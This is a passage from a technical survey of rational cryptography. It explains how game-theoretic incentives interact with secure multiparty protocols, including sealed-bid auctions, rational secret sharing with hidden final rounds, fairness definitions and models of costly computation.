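If Bob bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. If Alice bids *b*, up to 50, she wins with probability *b*/50. If the item is worth *v* to her, she gains *v* − *b* when she wins, so her expected gain is (*v* − *b*) × *b*/50. This is largest when *b* = *v*/2. If the item is worth 80 to her, she bids 40, wins 80% of the time, and gains 32 on average. Bidding half is the best response to a rival who bids half, so it is an equilibrium for both to do so.

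If a perfectly secure protocol replaces the auctioneer, nobody learns a losing bid, nobody can adjust a bid to someone else's, and the result is correct. Each bidder still bids only half of what the item is worth to them. By the carry-over argument, a completely fair protocol preserves this equilibrium just as it would preserve a truthful one.

False inputs do little harm here, because the bidder who values the item most still wins. If the parties need true values for some other purpose, they have to change the functionality. They can make the winner pay the second-highest bid. Alice's bid then decides whether she wins, but not what she pays, so she cannot do better than to bid her true value. Alternatively, the trusted party can lower the bids for them. If it halves both values and then runs a first-price auction, Alice and Bob have no reason to halve them again. This is an instance of the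 revelation principle from game theory, which says that if the functionality does to the inputs whatever the parties would do in equilibrium, then telling the truth is an equilibrium.

### When the parties also do the work

Reporting inputs truthfully is not enough if the parties also have to carry messages and do the calculations. Suppose the bidders in a second-price auction run it on their own computers, and Bob's bid reaches the others through Alice's. She is willing to enter her true value, but if she is about to win and Bob's bid is the second highest, she would benefit from not passing it on, because it sets the price she pays.

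Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, deal with this problem in networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to different owners. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but Shneidman and Parkes ask, "given a choice, would a node choose to follow it?" They call an implementation faithful if no node would choose to deviate from it. They start from a mechanism in which telling a central authority the truth is always in a node's interest, and look for ways to spread the authority's work over the nodes. Each node must then have an incentive to tell the truth, pass on messages and do its share of the computing.

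By the carry-over argument, a completely fair secure protocol achieves the last two whenever the first holds. But that argument assumes that running the protocol doesn't itself affect the parties' payoffs. If it takes time or money, a party may save some by skipping its checks and relying on the other parties' checks.

Some recent protocols pay the parties to be faithful and use encryption only to protect their secrets. Teranishi, Kogiso and Tanaka (2025), in *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus*, consider agents that must agree on the average of their private numbers, such as robots choosing a meeting point. Each agent repeatedly moves its current value towards those of its neighbours until all the values are the same. An agent that wants the result close to its own number can cheat by refusing to change its value.

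The protocol prevents this with a tax. An agent's cost is the square of the distance between the result and its own number, and its tax is the sum of the other agents' costs. Each agent's cost plus tax therefore equals the sum of all the squared distances. This sum is smallest when the result is the true average, so an agent who pulls the result towards its own number raises its tax by more than it lowers its cost.

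The agents exchange only encrypted values. Beforehand, a supervisor gives them random numbers that hide each neighbour's contribution but cancel out when an agent adds the contributions. Teranishi and colleagues prove that this hides the agents' numbers from semi-honest parties. They don't need a proof against malicious parties, because the tax gives selfish agents a reason to follow the protocol. The numbers stay hidden even if some agents pool what they learn, as long as every agent receives messages from more neighbours than there are agents pooling.

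In a simulation, five agents had the numbers 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. When the agent with the 2 followed the protocol, it had a cost of 1.85 and a tax of 8.80, for a total of 10.65. (The paper gives the total as 1.65, evidently a misprint.) When it refused to move, the others came to it. Its cost fell to 0, but its tax rose to 14.43.

The figures of 1.85 and 8.80 fit a result of about 0.64, but the average of the five numbers is 1. The difference probably arises because the links in the simulated network do not meet the theorem's condition that each agent's incoming and outgoing links have the same total weight. The agent whose number is 2 could then have lowered its total from 10.65 to about 10 by overstating that number just enough to bring the result to 1.

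Even when the condition holds, the incentive is exact only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, though enough rounds make the possible gain from cheating arbitrarily small. An agent's report of its own cost affects only the others' taxes, so the agent neither gains nor loses by lying about it. The taxes do not add up to zero, and every agent might prefer not to take part. Teranishi and colleagues treat the tax as a contractual fee for the supervisor's service. The supervisor checks the payments and must not collude with any agent, because the random numbers it hands out would reveal the neighbours' values. The agents therefore still need a trusted party to collect the tax, although it does not see their numbers.

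## 2004 to 2011: why selfish parties stay silent, and protocols they would finish

If Alice quits a protocol that draws private advice for a game, Bob can punish her when they play it. Often there is no game, because the parties only want to learn something. Bob can then punish Alice only by withholding information she still lacks. In 2004, Halpern and Teague studied the simplest case, in which several people hold shares of a secret and want to reconstruct it.

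They make three assumptions about what the parties want. The value of an outcome to a party depends only on who learns the secret. Each party prefers any outcome in which it learns the secret to any in which it doesn't. Whether or not it learns the secret, it prefers that fewer others do. They also assume that the dealer signs the shares, so nobody can pass off a false one, and that all parties send their messages at the same time.

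### Why silence beats sending

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold shares of the secret number 4, and any two shares reveal it. Alice must decide whether to send her share to the other two without knowing what they will do.

| Who else sends | If Alice sends | If Alice stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Bob and Carol learn the secret | Nobody learns it |
| Bob | All three learn it | Alice and Carol learn it |
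| Bob and Carol | All three learn it | All three learn it |

Alice does better by staying silent in the first two rows and equally well in the third, so silence weakly dominates sending. The same is true for Bob and Carol, so none of them learns the secret, although all three want to.

Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, distinguish two cases by how many holders turn up. If more turn up than the secret needs, it is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to send, because one silent holder changes nothing. This equilibrium is fragile, since that holder also loses nothing by staying silent. If exactly as many turn up as the secret needs, everyone sending isn't an equilibrium, because a holder who stays silent while the others send is the only one to learn the secret. Everyone staying silent is an equilibrium in both cases.

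### The last-round argument

An obvious remedy is to exchange information over several rounds and stop helping anyone who fails to send. Halpern and Teague showed that this doesn't work if everyone knows when the protocol must end. In the last round nobody has to fear later punishment, so nobody sends anything useful. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists make the same argument about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating, but each gains more by cheating. If they know how many rounds they will play, they cheat from the start.

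The formal version uses iterated deletion, which removes every party's weakly dominated strategies, then any that are weakly dominated among those left, and repeats until no weakly dominated strategies remain. Halpern and Teague accept a protocol only if following it is a Nash equilibrium that survives this process. They proved that a protocol with a known limit on its length fails this test if anyone learns the secret from it.

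The full proof is harder than the sketch. Deleting a strategy requires showing that a better alternative has not been deleted, and that the other parties can still play in some way that makes the alternative strictly better. Halpern and Teague therefore had to work out almost exactly which strategies are deleted at each step.

The theorem also covers the joint computation of any non-constant function and the exchange of secrets between two parties. All the standard protocols for these tasks had a known last round, so none of them passes the test if the parties have these preferences, however good its security proof. Halpern and Teague note that the theorem fails if the test is instead trembling-hand equilibrium, which allows for small mistakes by the other players.

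### A protocol with no known last round

The solution is to keep the parties from knowing which round is the last. Suppose all three shares are needed to recover the secret. Each party tosses a coin and sends its share if the coin lands heads, and afterwards everyone reveals their coins. If anyone who tossed heads has not sent a share, the others stop for good. Otherwise, if the secret is still hidden, the dealer issues fresh shares and they try again. If Alice tosses heads but withholds her share, she learns the secret alone only if Bob and Carol both tossed heads.

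This version has a flaw. If Alice and Bob have heads and Carol has tails, Carol gets both of their shares and adds her own. She knows the secret, they don't, and she has no reason to go on. Halpern and Teague therefore arranged the coins so that exactly two parties never send:

1. The dealer gives each party a signed share.
2. Each party secretly picks a bit, which is 1 with probability α.
3. The parties work out the exclusive-or of the three bits. Each splits its bit into two random-looking bits whose exclusive-or is the original, and gives one to each of the others. Bob combines the piece he got from Carol with his own bit and sends the result to Alice. She combines it with the piece she got from Carol, which tells her whether Bob's and Carol's bits are equal, but not what they are. Bob and Carol learn the same about the other two bits.
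4. If the exclusive-or of all three bits is 1, every party whose own bit is 1 sends its share.
5. If the exclusive-or is 0 and nobody has sent a share, or it is 1 and exactly one party has, the dealer issues fresh shares and they start again. In any other case they stop, because either everyone has the secret or somebody has cheated.

| Bits that are 1 | Probability | Probability if α = 0.3 | What happens |
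|---|---|---|---|
| Three | α³ | 2.7% | All send, and all learn the secret |
| Two | 3α²(1 − α) | 18.9% | Nobody sends |
| One | 3α(1 − α)² | 44.1% | One party sends, and nobody learns the secret |
| None | (1 − α)³ | 34.3% | Nobody sends |

Alice is tempted to cheat only when she is supposed to send, which is when her own bit and the exclusive-or are both 1. She then knows that Bob's and Carol's bits are equal. The probability that both are 1, so that they are about to send their shares, is

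*q* = α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

If Alice withholds her share, she learns the secret alone with probability *q*. Otherwise, Bob and Carol have bits of 0 and expect one share. When it doesn't come, they stop for good and nobody learns the secret. If she sends her share, everybody eventually learns the secret.

Suppose that learning the secret alone is worth 10 to her, learning it along with everyone else is worth 2, and nobody learning it is worth 0. Withholding gives her 10*q* on average and sending gives her 2, so she sends if *q* is below 1/5. Since *q* = α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), this requires 4α² < (1 − α)², so α must be below 1/3. At α = 0.3, *q* is about 0.155 and withholding gives her only 1.55 on average.

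She gains nothing by cheating earlier. If she picks her own bit dishonestly, *q* stays the same, because it depends only on Bob's and Carol's bits. If she fails to send one of the bits in step 3, the others stop.

The protocol is slow. An attempt succeeds with probability α³ and takes five rounds, so the expected length is 5/α³ rounds, or about 185 at α = 0.3. If learning the secret alone were worth 100 instead of 10, *q* would have to be below 1/50 and α below 1/8, and the parties would need more than 2,560 rounds on average. The assumptions ignore this delay, since utility depends only on who learns the secret. If each round lowered the parties' utility, they might not start.

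For more than three parties, Halpern and Teague divide the group into three parts, and a leader from each part collects its members' shares and runs the protocol on their behalf. They thought that two parties could not share a secret rationally, even with randomized protocols.

Halpern and Teague extended the result to joint computation by combining it with the protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. The parties work through the circuit on shares as usual, and use the random protocol only at the end, to combine the shares of the result. If there are at least three parties and the function is non-cooperatively computable, meaning they would tell a trusted party the truth, this gives a protocol that survives iterated deletion and has a constant expected length. It assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that there are one-to-one functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The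 designer also has to know enough about everyone's utilities to choose a small enough α. Halpern and Teague thought this reasonable in practice, but asked whether a single protocol could work for all utilities.

### Real and dummy iterations

Gordon and Katz found a protocol for two parties. They accepted the impossibility proof but noticed that it assumes the dealer always deals shares of the true secret. In their protocol, the dealer usually deals shares of a dummy value.

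Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 9 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so that 10 cannot be the secret. In each iteration, the dealer gives Alice and Bob fresh shares of the secret with probability β, and of 10 otherwise. Neither can tell which from one share alone. Alice and Bob send each other their shares at the same time. If the shares combine to 10, they go on to the next iteration, and if they combine to anything else, that is the secret. If one of them fails to send, the other never sends anything again.

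If Alice withholds her share, she learns the secret alone with probability β and otherwise never learns it. Write *U*⁺ for the utility of learning it alone, *U* for the case in which both learn it, and *U*⁻ for the case in which neither does. She follows the protocol if

*U* > β*U*⁺ + (1 − β)*U*⁻.

With utilities of 10, 2 and 0, β must be below 1/5, so Gordon and Katz's protocol takes a little over five iterations on average. With the same utilities, α is below 1/3, so Halpern and Teague's three-party protocol needs at least 27 attempts, and each attempt is longer. Gordon and Katz's protocol also works for larger groups without leaders, whereas in Halpern and Teague's version the three leaders could pool the shares they have collected and keep the secret to themselves.

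The coin toss of Moran, Naor and Segev hides a special round in a similar way to limit what a malicious party can gain. Hiding the round can remove a rational party's incentive to cheat altogether, because a rational party that guesses wrong and quits too early loses the secret, while a malicious party that does so loses nothing it cares about.

A dealer who must be present in every iteration could tell the parties the secret, so Gordon and Katz replace the dealer with a secure protocol. In each iteration the parties enter the signed shares they received at the start, and the protocol gives them new shares of either the secret or a dummy. Security with abort is enough, because a party that takes its output and quits has only one new share, which reveals nothing. To compute a function using the same method, the parties first compute shares of the result and then reveal it through real and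 dummy iterations, with a dummy that the function can never produce.

Gordon and Katz call this simple in concept but inefficient, because the parties must run a whole secure computation in every iteration. It still requires them to send their shares simultaneously, because if one party could wait to see what the others send, everyone would wait.

### Coalitions and malicious parties

Abraham and co-authors independently designed a similar protocol in 2006 and proved that it withstands coalitions. If a coalition is too small to recover the secret, its pooled shares don't reveal whether an iteration is real. It therefore faces the same gamble as Alice, and β only has to be small enough to deter every member. The paper also extends the result to groups in which a few players have unexpected utilities and so may seem irrational to the others.

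In *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos assumed no honest parties, only rational and malicious ones. With *n* parties, the result needs half the shares (rounded up), and the number of malicious parties may be up to two less than that. With ten parties, any five shares reveal the result and up to three parties may be malicious.

Each iteration is real or a dummy with equal probability, whatever the parties' utilities are. Suppose Alice withholds her share. At least six other rational parties send theirs, and five shares are enough, so everyone learns the result if the iteration is real. If it is a dummy, the others notice that she sent nothing, and they stop. She can lose by withholding but can never become the only one who knows the result, so it doesn't matter how much she would value that. This answers Halpern and Teague's question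 about a single protocol for all utilities, provided that there are spare shares.

Four malicious parties out of ten would be too many. They could give their four shares to each of two rational parties, who would add their own share, learn the result and leave. The other four rational parties would be one share short.

Rational parties might also make private deals. To deter this, the protocol requires a party to stop for good if it receives any message outside the public channel, unless it knows that the message comes from the adversary. The parties also stop if anyone fails to do its part, so a single malicious party can prevent everybody from getting the result. The protocol works only for functions that meet two conditions. Malicious parties must not be able to change the result by lying about their inputs, which rules out a majority vote, and they must not be able to work out the result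 with the help of one rational party. Reconstructing a secret from its shares meets both conditions because the shares contain redundant information, as in an error-correcting code.

A few honest parties make the task much easier. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) gives a two-round protocol for opening a shared secret over an ordinary broadcast channel, where messages need not be simultaneous. All parties learn the secret with high probability, even if some stop early or send wrong messages. The honest parties can be a small minority, whereas the standard theorems that guarantee complete fairness need an honest majority.

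### A last round that is very far away

Kol and Naor objected to iterated deletion, the test that Halpern and Teague had introduced and others had adopted. It doesn't remove the strategy of sending one's share in the first round and nothing afterwards, although sending nothing at all should dominate that strategy. The other players might reveal their shares in the second round only if the party spoke in the first, and against such players speaking once is better than silence. One can invent similar players that keep many other bad strategies from being deleted, so passing the test means little. This is a further reason why Kol and Naor prefer strict equilibria.

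They also found a hidden last round in the protocols that replace the dealer with cryptography. Alice can follow such a protocol exactly while testing one possible key per iteration on the messages from the first iteration, and write down the right key when she finds it. After as many iterations as there are keys, she can recover the secret by herself and has no reason to continue. Everybody knows this, so the last-round argument applies again, all the way back to the first iteration.

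With 128-bit keys, this last round comes after 2¹²⁸ iterations. If β is 1/5, the chance of reaching even the two-hundredth iteration is less than one in 10¹⁹. Kol and Naor reply that the argument holds however unlikely the last round is, just as it holds for an ordinary protocol with a known end. Their logic is correct, but the argument predicts what Alice will do only if she believes that Bob will reason backwards through 2¹²⁸ steps and expects her to do the same.

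In Kol and Naor's first remedy, which uses no encryption, the dealer gives the parties shares of different, random lengths. Nobody knows how long the others' shares are, so nobody can tell which iteration is the last, and following the protocol is a strict equilibrium at every stage. The expected length of a share is finite, but there is no upper limit. Kol and Naor proved that this lack of a limit is unavoidable if the parties can only broadcast and the dealer has left. If shares come from a finite set, no protocol is a strict equilibrium, and for two parties none is even a Nash equilibrium. Such a protocol always reaches a point that everybody can recognise, when some parties don't yet know the secret but all of them will after the next messages, and a rational party sends nothing useful then.

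The method with long shares does not extend to functions of the parties' own inputs. Kol and Naor solved this in a second paper of 2008, *Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information*, with an encryption scheme in which most keys destroy the message. To encrypt a bit, a party picks a random number *y* and sends *y*² for a 0, or *y*² times a public number *x* for a 1, modulo the product *N* of two secret primes. Take *N* = 15 as a toy example. The squares of numbers that share no factor with 15 are 1 and 4:

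- If *x* = 2, a 0 becomes 1 or 4, and a 1 becomes 2 or 8. Anyone who can recognise squares can read the bit.
- If *x* = 4, a 0 becomes 1 or 4, and a 1 also becomes 1 or 4. Nobody can ever read the bit, however much they compute.

When *N* is large, there is no known practical way to tell the two kinds of *x* apart without the primes. In each iteration, the parties run a secure protocol that creates a new key, which works with probability β. They broadcast their encrypted shares, check them with another secure protocol, and then simultaneously reveal what they need to reconstruct the private key. If the key works, they decrypt the shares and recover the secret. If not, the messages they have sent contain no information about the secret, so Alice has nothing to attack later. This requires two secure computations per iteration. The parties can also avoid simultaneous messages, but then the protocol's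 expected length grows in proportion to the number of possible results.

Psomas and colleagues instead suggest ignoring events that are too rare to notice. In their pseudo-Nash equilibrium, a player imagines playing the game *m* times with the recommended strategy and *m* times with a deviation, and compares the average payoffs. The deviation counts as an improvement only if its average is higher noticeably more often than it is lower. If Alice guesses keys at random, her expected utility rises slightly, which is enough to break an ordinary Nash equilibrium. But in any realistic number of trials she never guesses right, so the averages are the same, however large the prize.

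They prove that an equilibrium of a game with unbreakable cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces it, as long as the real cryptography's security doesn't depend on how the parties behave. They evaluate strategies from the start of the game, whereas Kol and Naor worry about what players would do if they actually reached the distant round. The two approaches therefore differ on whether that question matters.

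### Ordinary networks

Simultaneous messages are hard to arrange over the internet. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, 2010) removed the need for them with protocols in which the parties don't learn that an iteration was the real one until the next iteration.

In the two-party version, the dealer secretly picks the real iteration in advance, using the probability β. Alice and Bob each get a key that produces a random-looking number for every iteration, which the other can check but not predict. The dealer also gives each of them the secret masked with the other's number for the real iteration. In each iteration they exchange their current numbers and use them to unmask what the dealer gave them. This yields the secret in the real iteration and a random value in every other, and they learn which iteration was real only in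 the next one.

Suppose Bob waits for Alice's number before sending his own. He may then have the secret, but he can't tell, so stopping early is the same gamble as before. If he stops and the iteration was not the real one, he is left with a random value. By the time he learns which iteration was real, Alice has the secret too.

Bob can also guess the secret without taking part. With utilities of 10, 2 and 0 and 100 equally likely secrets, a guess is worth 0.1 if Alice learns nothing, so β must be below about 0.19. With only five possible secrets, a guess is worth 2, as much as running the protocol. With fewer it is worth more, so two people with these preferences could not exchange a single random bit.

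The parties need neither a secure computation in every iteration nor a broadcast channel. The protocol works even if messages between pairs of parties arrive with unpredictable delays, which Halpern and Teague had conjectured to be impossible. At every point, a party may legally send only one message, so nobody can hide a signal to a partner in it. Earlier protocols needed physical envelopes or unusual networks to prevent this.

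In return, the parties must know nothing about the secret beforehand. If the secret is a password, Bob can try out each value he gets, recognise the right one, and stop before he sends his number. Asharov and Lindell showed that this weakness is unavoidable when messages are not simultaneous.

### What the designer has to know

All the two-party protocols use a parameter that depends on how much the parties value being the only one to learn the secret. Asharov and Lindell proved in *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* that this dependence is unavoidable for two parties. In any fixed protocol, Alice has some chance *p* of being the only one to learn the secret if she stops at the right moment. If both learning it is worth 2 to her and failing to learn it is worth 0, she will try this when being the only one is worth more than 2/*p*. The designer can make *p* smaller,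 but some utility will always exceed 2/*p*.

With three or more parties, a single protocol can work for all utilities of reasonable size, because spare shares can prevent any party from learning the secret alone. Asharov and Lindell constructed such a protocol that runs in a constant expected number of rounds and also withstands coalitions.

Alice might care more about making Bob believe something false than about learning the secret, a preference the usual assumptions rule out. In the protocol for ordinary networks, she can stop after the first few iterations, and Bob will then take his last random value for the secret. Fuchsbauer and colleagues treat a wrong answer as no worse for Bob than no answer, so their analysis doesn't count this as an attack. Asharov and Lindell showed that without simultaneous messages, only a designer who knows how much the parties gain from misleading each other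 can prevent it.

Designers who are unsure of the parties' utilities can choose a very small β to be safe, but the expected number of iterations is 1/β, so overestimating the parties' selfishness makes the protocol slower. If designers underestimate it, rational parties will abandon the protocol.

### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

These protocols all rely on the threat that if one party withholds its share, the others will stop for good. Suppose Alice withholds hers in a dummy iteration of Gordon and Katz's protocol. Neither she nor Bob has the secret, which both want, so both would gain if Bob forgave her and they continued. If Alice expects forgiveness, she should withhold her share every time, because she sometimes learns the secret alone and otherwise loses nothing.

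Bob's threat is somewhat credible. If he expects Alice to stay silent from now on, his best reply is to stay silent too, and the same is true for her. But the punishment depends entirely on this shared expectation, and one message from Alice promising to behave might change that expectation.

The usual way to exclude empty threats is to require subgame perfection, which means the strategies must be an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves, including moves that nobody is supposed to make. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, explain why this is too strict for cryptography. For any encrypted message, there is a program that already contains the decrypted text, so after every message some program does better than the honest one.

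A weaker rule would require the strategy to do well on average over all messages. Gradwohl and colleagues use a small game to show that this is too weak. Alice picks a number, applies a function that is hard to invert, and sends Bob the result. Bob then tries to guess her number. If he is right, he gains 1 and she loses 1, and if he is wrong, he loses 1 and she gains 1. But if both of them send the message 0, each gains 2, and if only one does, each loses 2.

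If both choose at random among the other messages, they satisfy the weaker rule. But Alice would do better to send 0, because Bob would then rather answer with 0 and gain 2 than lose 2. His plan to answer at random is an empty threat. The average covers only messages that Alice is supposed to send, so it doesn't reflect this.

"Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols" (2010) calls a Nash equilibrium threat-free if neither player could gain by deviating when the other then responds in its own interest. The paper gives a protocol that meets this definition and replaces a mediator for two players, though only for some kinds of advice.

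They left rational secret sharing for later work. Their definition covers two players who take turns, so it doesn't apply directly to protocols with simultaneous messages. They suggest that the old method of gradual release comes close to satisfying it. If a cheat is never more than a small amount ε ahead of the other party, then no chain of deviations and responses can yield much more than ε. But ε shrinks only polynomially in the number of rounds, and their definition requires the gain to be negligible.

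### Repeated exchanges

Parties who expect to deal with each other again have more to lose by cheating. Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, consider three agents who have infinitely many items to exchange. Alice and Bob trade through Carol, who is supposed to make sure that both deliver. Carol could help Alice take an item from Bob without giving one in return, but Bob would then stop trading with both of them. Carol would lose a trading partner and gain nothing, so she has no reason to help. Each agent can be the intermediary for the other two.

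Their agents are nastier than Halpern and Teague's, because they will harm others whenever they lose nothing by it. A protocol is safe if no coalition can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members, which Brice and colleagues call a strong secure equilibrium. A computer can check this for protocols with finitely many states. In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (academic year 2024–2025), Brice proves that for the most general goals considered, the time this check takes can grow exponentially with the size of the description. The example depends on trade that never ends, because if the agents knew which exchange was the last, Carol could help Alice in that one without losing anything.

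*Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (2026) deals with a similar conflict of interest over goods that can be copied for free, such as data. An agent gains 1 from each new item but loses some value whenever another agent gets one. Suppose Alice loses 0.3 when Bob gets an item and 0.4 when Carol does. If Alice swaps with Bob, she gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If Bob swaps with Carol instead, Alice loses 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

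The paper's protocol, CLEAR, makes it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to accept the swaps. If Alice refuses, she gets fewer items or less valuable swaps, and the number of swaps among the others can only rise. The others hurt her by continuing to trade, so nobody has to carry out a threat against her.

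## 2010 to 2022: joining the cryptographic and game-theoretic definitions

If a protocol is secure and completely fair, selfish players who would use a trusted party will also run the protocol, by the carry-over argument. Around 2010, cryptographers began to ask whether, conversely, a protocol that selfish players follow must also be secure, and how the answer depends on what the players want.

### Secrecy and correctness as equilibria

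*Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation* (Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, 2011) studied two-party protocols in which each party runs its program as written but chooses, before every message, whether to continue or quit. This turns the protocol into a game, and whether continuing to the end is a Nash equilibrium depends on the parties' payoffs. Asharov and colleagues looked for payoffs under which it is an equilibrium exactly when the protocol has a given security property.

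In the game for secrecy, Alice loses something when Bob learns too much about her bit. Suppose they compute the AND of their bits and Bob's bit is 0. The result is always 0, so Bob learns nothing from it about Alice's bit. Her bit is random, and after the protocol Bob guesses it by any efficient method. Alice loses 1 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. If she quits before the first message, he can only guess blindly, so her expected payoff is −½. If the protocol requires her to send him her bit, he always guesses right and her payoff is −1, so she does better by quitting. If the protocol keeps her bit secret, her expected payoff is about −½ either way, so she has no reason to quit.

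There is one such game for each combination of a guessing method and a pair of inputs that lead to the same result. Asharov and colleagues proved that a correct protocol for a deterministic function keeps the inputs secret if and only if continuing is a computational Nash equilibrium in all these games. The games must penalize Alice when Bob guesses right, rather than just reward Bob, because only she can prevent the leak by quitting and she needs a reason to do so.

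For correctness, a party gets a payoff of 1 for the right result, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 for never taking part. It therefore stays out of any protocol that gives wrong results with more than negligible probability, and continuing is an equilibrium exactly when the protocol is correct.

The games are tests, and a protocol has to pass all of them. Their payoffs are not meant to describe real people, who rarely value staying at home as much as getting the right answer. The equivalence covers only parties who stop early, not those who send false messages. Asharov and colleagues expected that malicious parties would require stronger kinds of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is enough in their games because the game ends as soon as one party quits, so there are no threats to carry out.

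### Fairness with partial knowledge

Complete fairness requires both parties to go from knowing nothing about the result to knowing all of it at the same point. Asharov and colleagues used a weaker definition that lets the parties learn about the result gradually, as long as neither learns more than the other. Each party's input is chosen at random from two values that both parties know. Whatever a party's own input is, the other's two possible inputs lead to different results, so each party starts with two possible results. If one party quits, both announce their best guess of the result. A party gets 1 if it alone is right, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. The protocol is fair if neither party can gain by quitting.

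For correct protocols, this condition is equivalent to two others that do not mention rational parties. Under the first, an adversary who can stop early, whatever its motives, cannot score noticeably above 0 in the same game. Under the second, called gradual release, no round raises either party's chance of predicting its result by more than a negligible amount. Asharov and colleagues also gave an ideal-world version, in which the simulator gives the trusted party a program that determines how much each party learns. The program must not give the corrupted party a better chance of getting the correct result than the honest party. A protocol secure in this sense meets the other three conditions, but the converse need not hold.

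Under gradual release, each round increases a party's chance of guessing its result by at most a negligible amount. Each party starts with a one-half chance, so if the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the security parameter, the chance is still about one half at the end. Asharov and colleagues accordingly proved that no protocol with polynomially many rounds is fair if it gives both parties the right result with probability noticeably above one half. The difficulty behind Cleve's theorem therefore remains even under this weaker notion of fairness.

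Fair protocols exist when the required probability of a correct output is one half or below. The parties can use a protocol that is secure with abort to compute a function that gives both of them the right result half the time and both the wrong result otherwise. Whoever sees an output first gains nothing by quitting, because that output is as likely to be wrong as right. With the exclusive-or, however, both parties receive the same random bit, which is independent of their inputs and so tells them nothing about the answer.

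### Do the parties need the result at all?

The impossibility result covers the exclusive-or of two random bits, with payoffs of 1, −1 and 0. Groce and Katz pointed out that in this case the parties do as well by guessing as with a completely fair trusted party. One party's gain is always the other's loss, so no computation can benefit both.

Groce and Katz therefore begin by requiring that using a completely fair trusted party in the ideal world be a strict Nash equilibrium, so that a party who stays away does worse. If parties can be malicious, entering a false input must also make them worse off. They proved that whenever these conditions hold, some protocol is a computational Nash equilibrium and gives both parties the correct result, except with negligible probability. The theorem holds for every deterministic function and every distribution of inputs. It assumes only that each party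 prefers being right to being wrong and, all else being equal, prefers that the other be wrong.

The protocol has a hidden real iteration, as in rational secret sharing:

1. The designer works out how each party would guess if the other stayed away from the trusted party. For the exclusive-or, each would toss a coin.
2. The parties run a protocol that is secure with abort to create a list of values for each of them. From a randomly chosen position onwards, both lists contain the true results. Before that position they contain random guesses of the kind worked out in step 1. The lists are in shares, so neither party can read them alone.
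3. In each iteration, Bob sends the share that reveals Alice's next value, and then Alice sends the share that reveals his.
4. If one party quits, the other outputs the last value it received.

In this protocol a dummy looks just like a real result, whereas in Gordon and Katz's protocol the parties recognise a dummy as soon as they combine their shares. If Alice quits before the real iteration, Bob's last value is the guess he would have made if she had never taken part. She is then no better off than if she had not used the trusted party, which by assumption is worse than using it. She gains only if she quits in the real iteration, when she has the result and Bob doesn't.

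For the exclusive-or, the test is met if Alice and Bob each value the right answer at ½ when both get it, since the trusted party then gives Alice ½ and guessing only ⅛. Let *p* be the probability that an iteration is the real one, given that the real one has not come before. If Alice quits after seeing her value, that value is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2, because it is certain to be right in the real iteration and right half the time otherwise. Bob's last value is right half the time. She expects

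(1 + *p*)/4 × ½ + (1 + *p*)/4 × 1 + (1 − *p*)/4 × (−1) = ⅛ + ⅝*p*.

This is less than ½ if *p* is below 3/5. At *p* = ½, quitting gives her about 0.44, so she continues, and the real iteration comes after two iterations on average. Once it has passed, Bob has the result too and she gains nothing by quitting. With the original payoffs, where both being right is worth 0, quitting gives her *p*/2 and continuing gives her 0, so she would quit however small *p* was.

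In general, Groce and Katz require *p* to be below *q*(*a* − *u*)/(*b* − *u*). Here *a* is Alice's utility if both are right, *b* is her utility if only she is, *u* is the most she can expect by staying away, and *q* is the smallest probability with which any possible result appears as a guess. In the example the bound is 3/14, which is stricter than necessary because the proof makes worst-case assumptions about a lucky quitter. If *q* were 0, some result would never appear as a guess, so seeing it would reveal the real iteration. The designer therefore mixes in a few completely random guesses.

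The protocol has a known last iteration, and Alice does better to quit if the real iteration has not come by then. With 100 iterations and *p* = ½, the chance that it has not come is less than one in 10²⁹, which is small enough to neglect in a computational Nash equilibrium. Kol and Naor's objection about reasoning backwards from a distant last round would still apply, and Groce and Katz left stronger kinds of equilibrium to later work. They also conjectured a partial converse, that if rational parties who may be malicious have a fair protocol for a function, then either the ideal world meets the test or the function has a completely fair protocol anyway.

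Asharov and colleagues chose payoffs to measure fairness against any attacker who can stop early, and their impossibility result is correct for that purpose. Groce and Katz instead use payoffs to describe what the parties want, so their theorem is useful only to a designer who knows those preferences.

### When computing has a cost

Halpern and Pass (2010) had already established a general link between simulation and equilibrium, which also covers malicious parties, in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*. They begin with a quiz in which you see a large odd number and win $2 if you correctly say whether it is prime, but lose $1,000 if you are wrong. You can also decline to answer and take $1. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so the best strategy is to work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar once the computing cost more than the extra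 dollar they could win. In Halpern and Pass's model, players choose programs, and their utility depends on what the programs cost to run as well as on the outcome.

Some familiar results fail in this model. For example, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if using a program that makes random choices reduces a player's payoff more than using one that doesn't. A player who randomises would do better to always play the move that beats the opponent's most likely one. If neither player randomises, at least one of them would want to switch moves.

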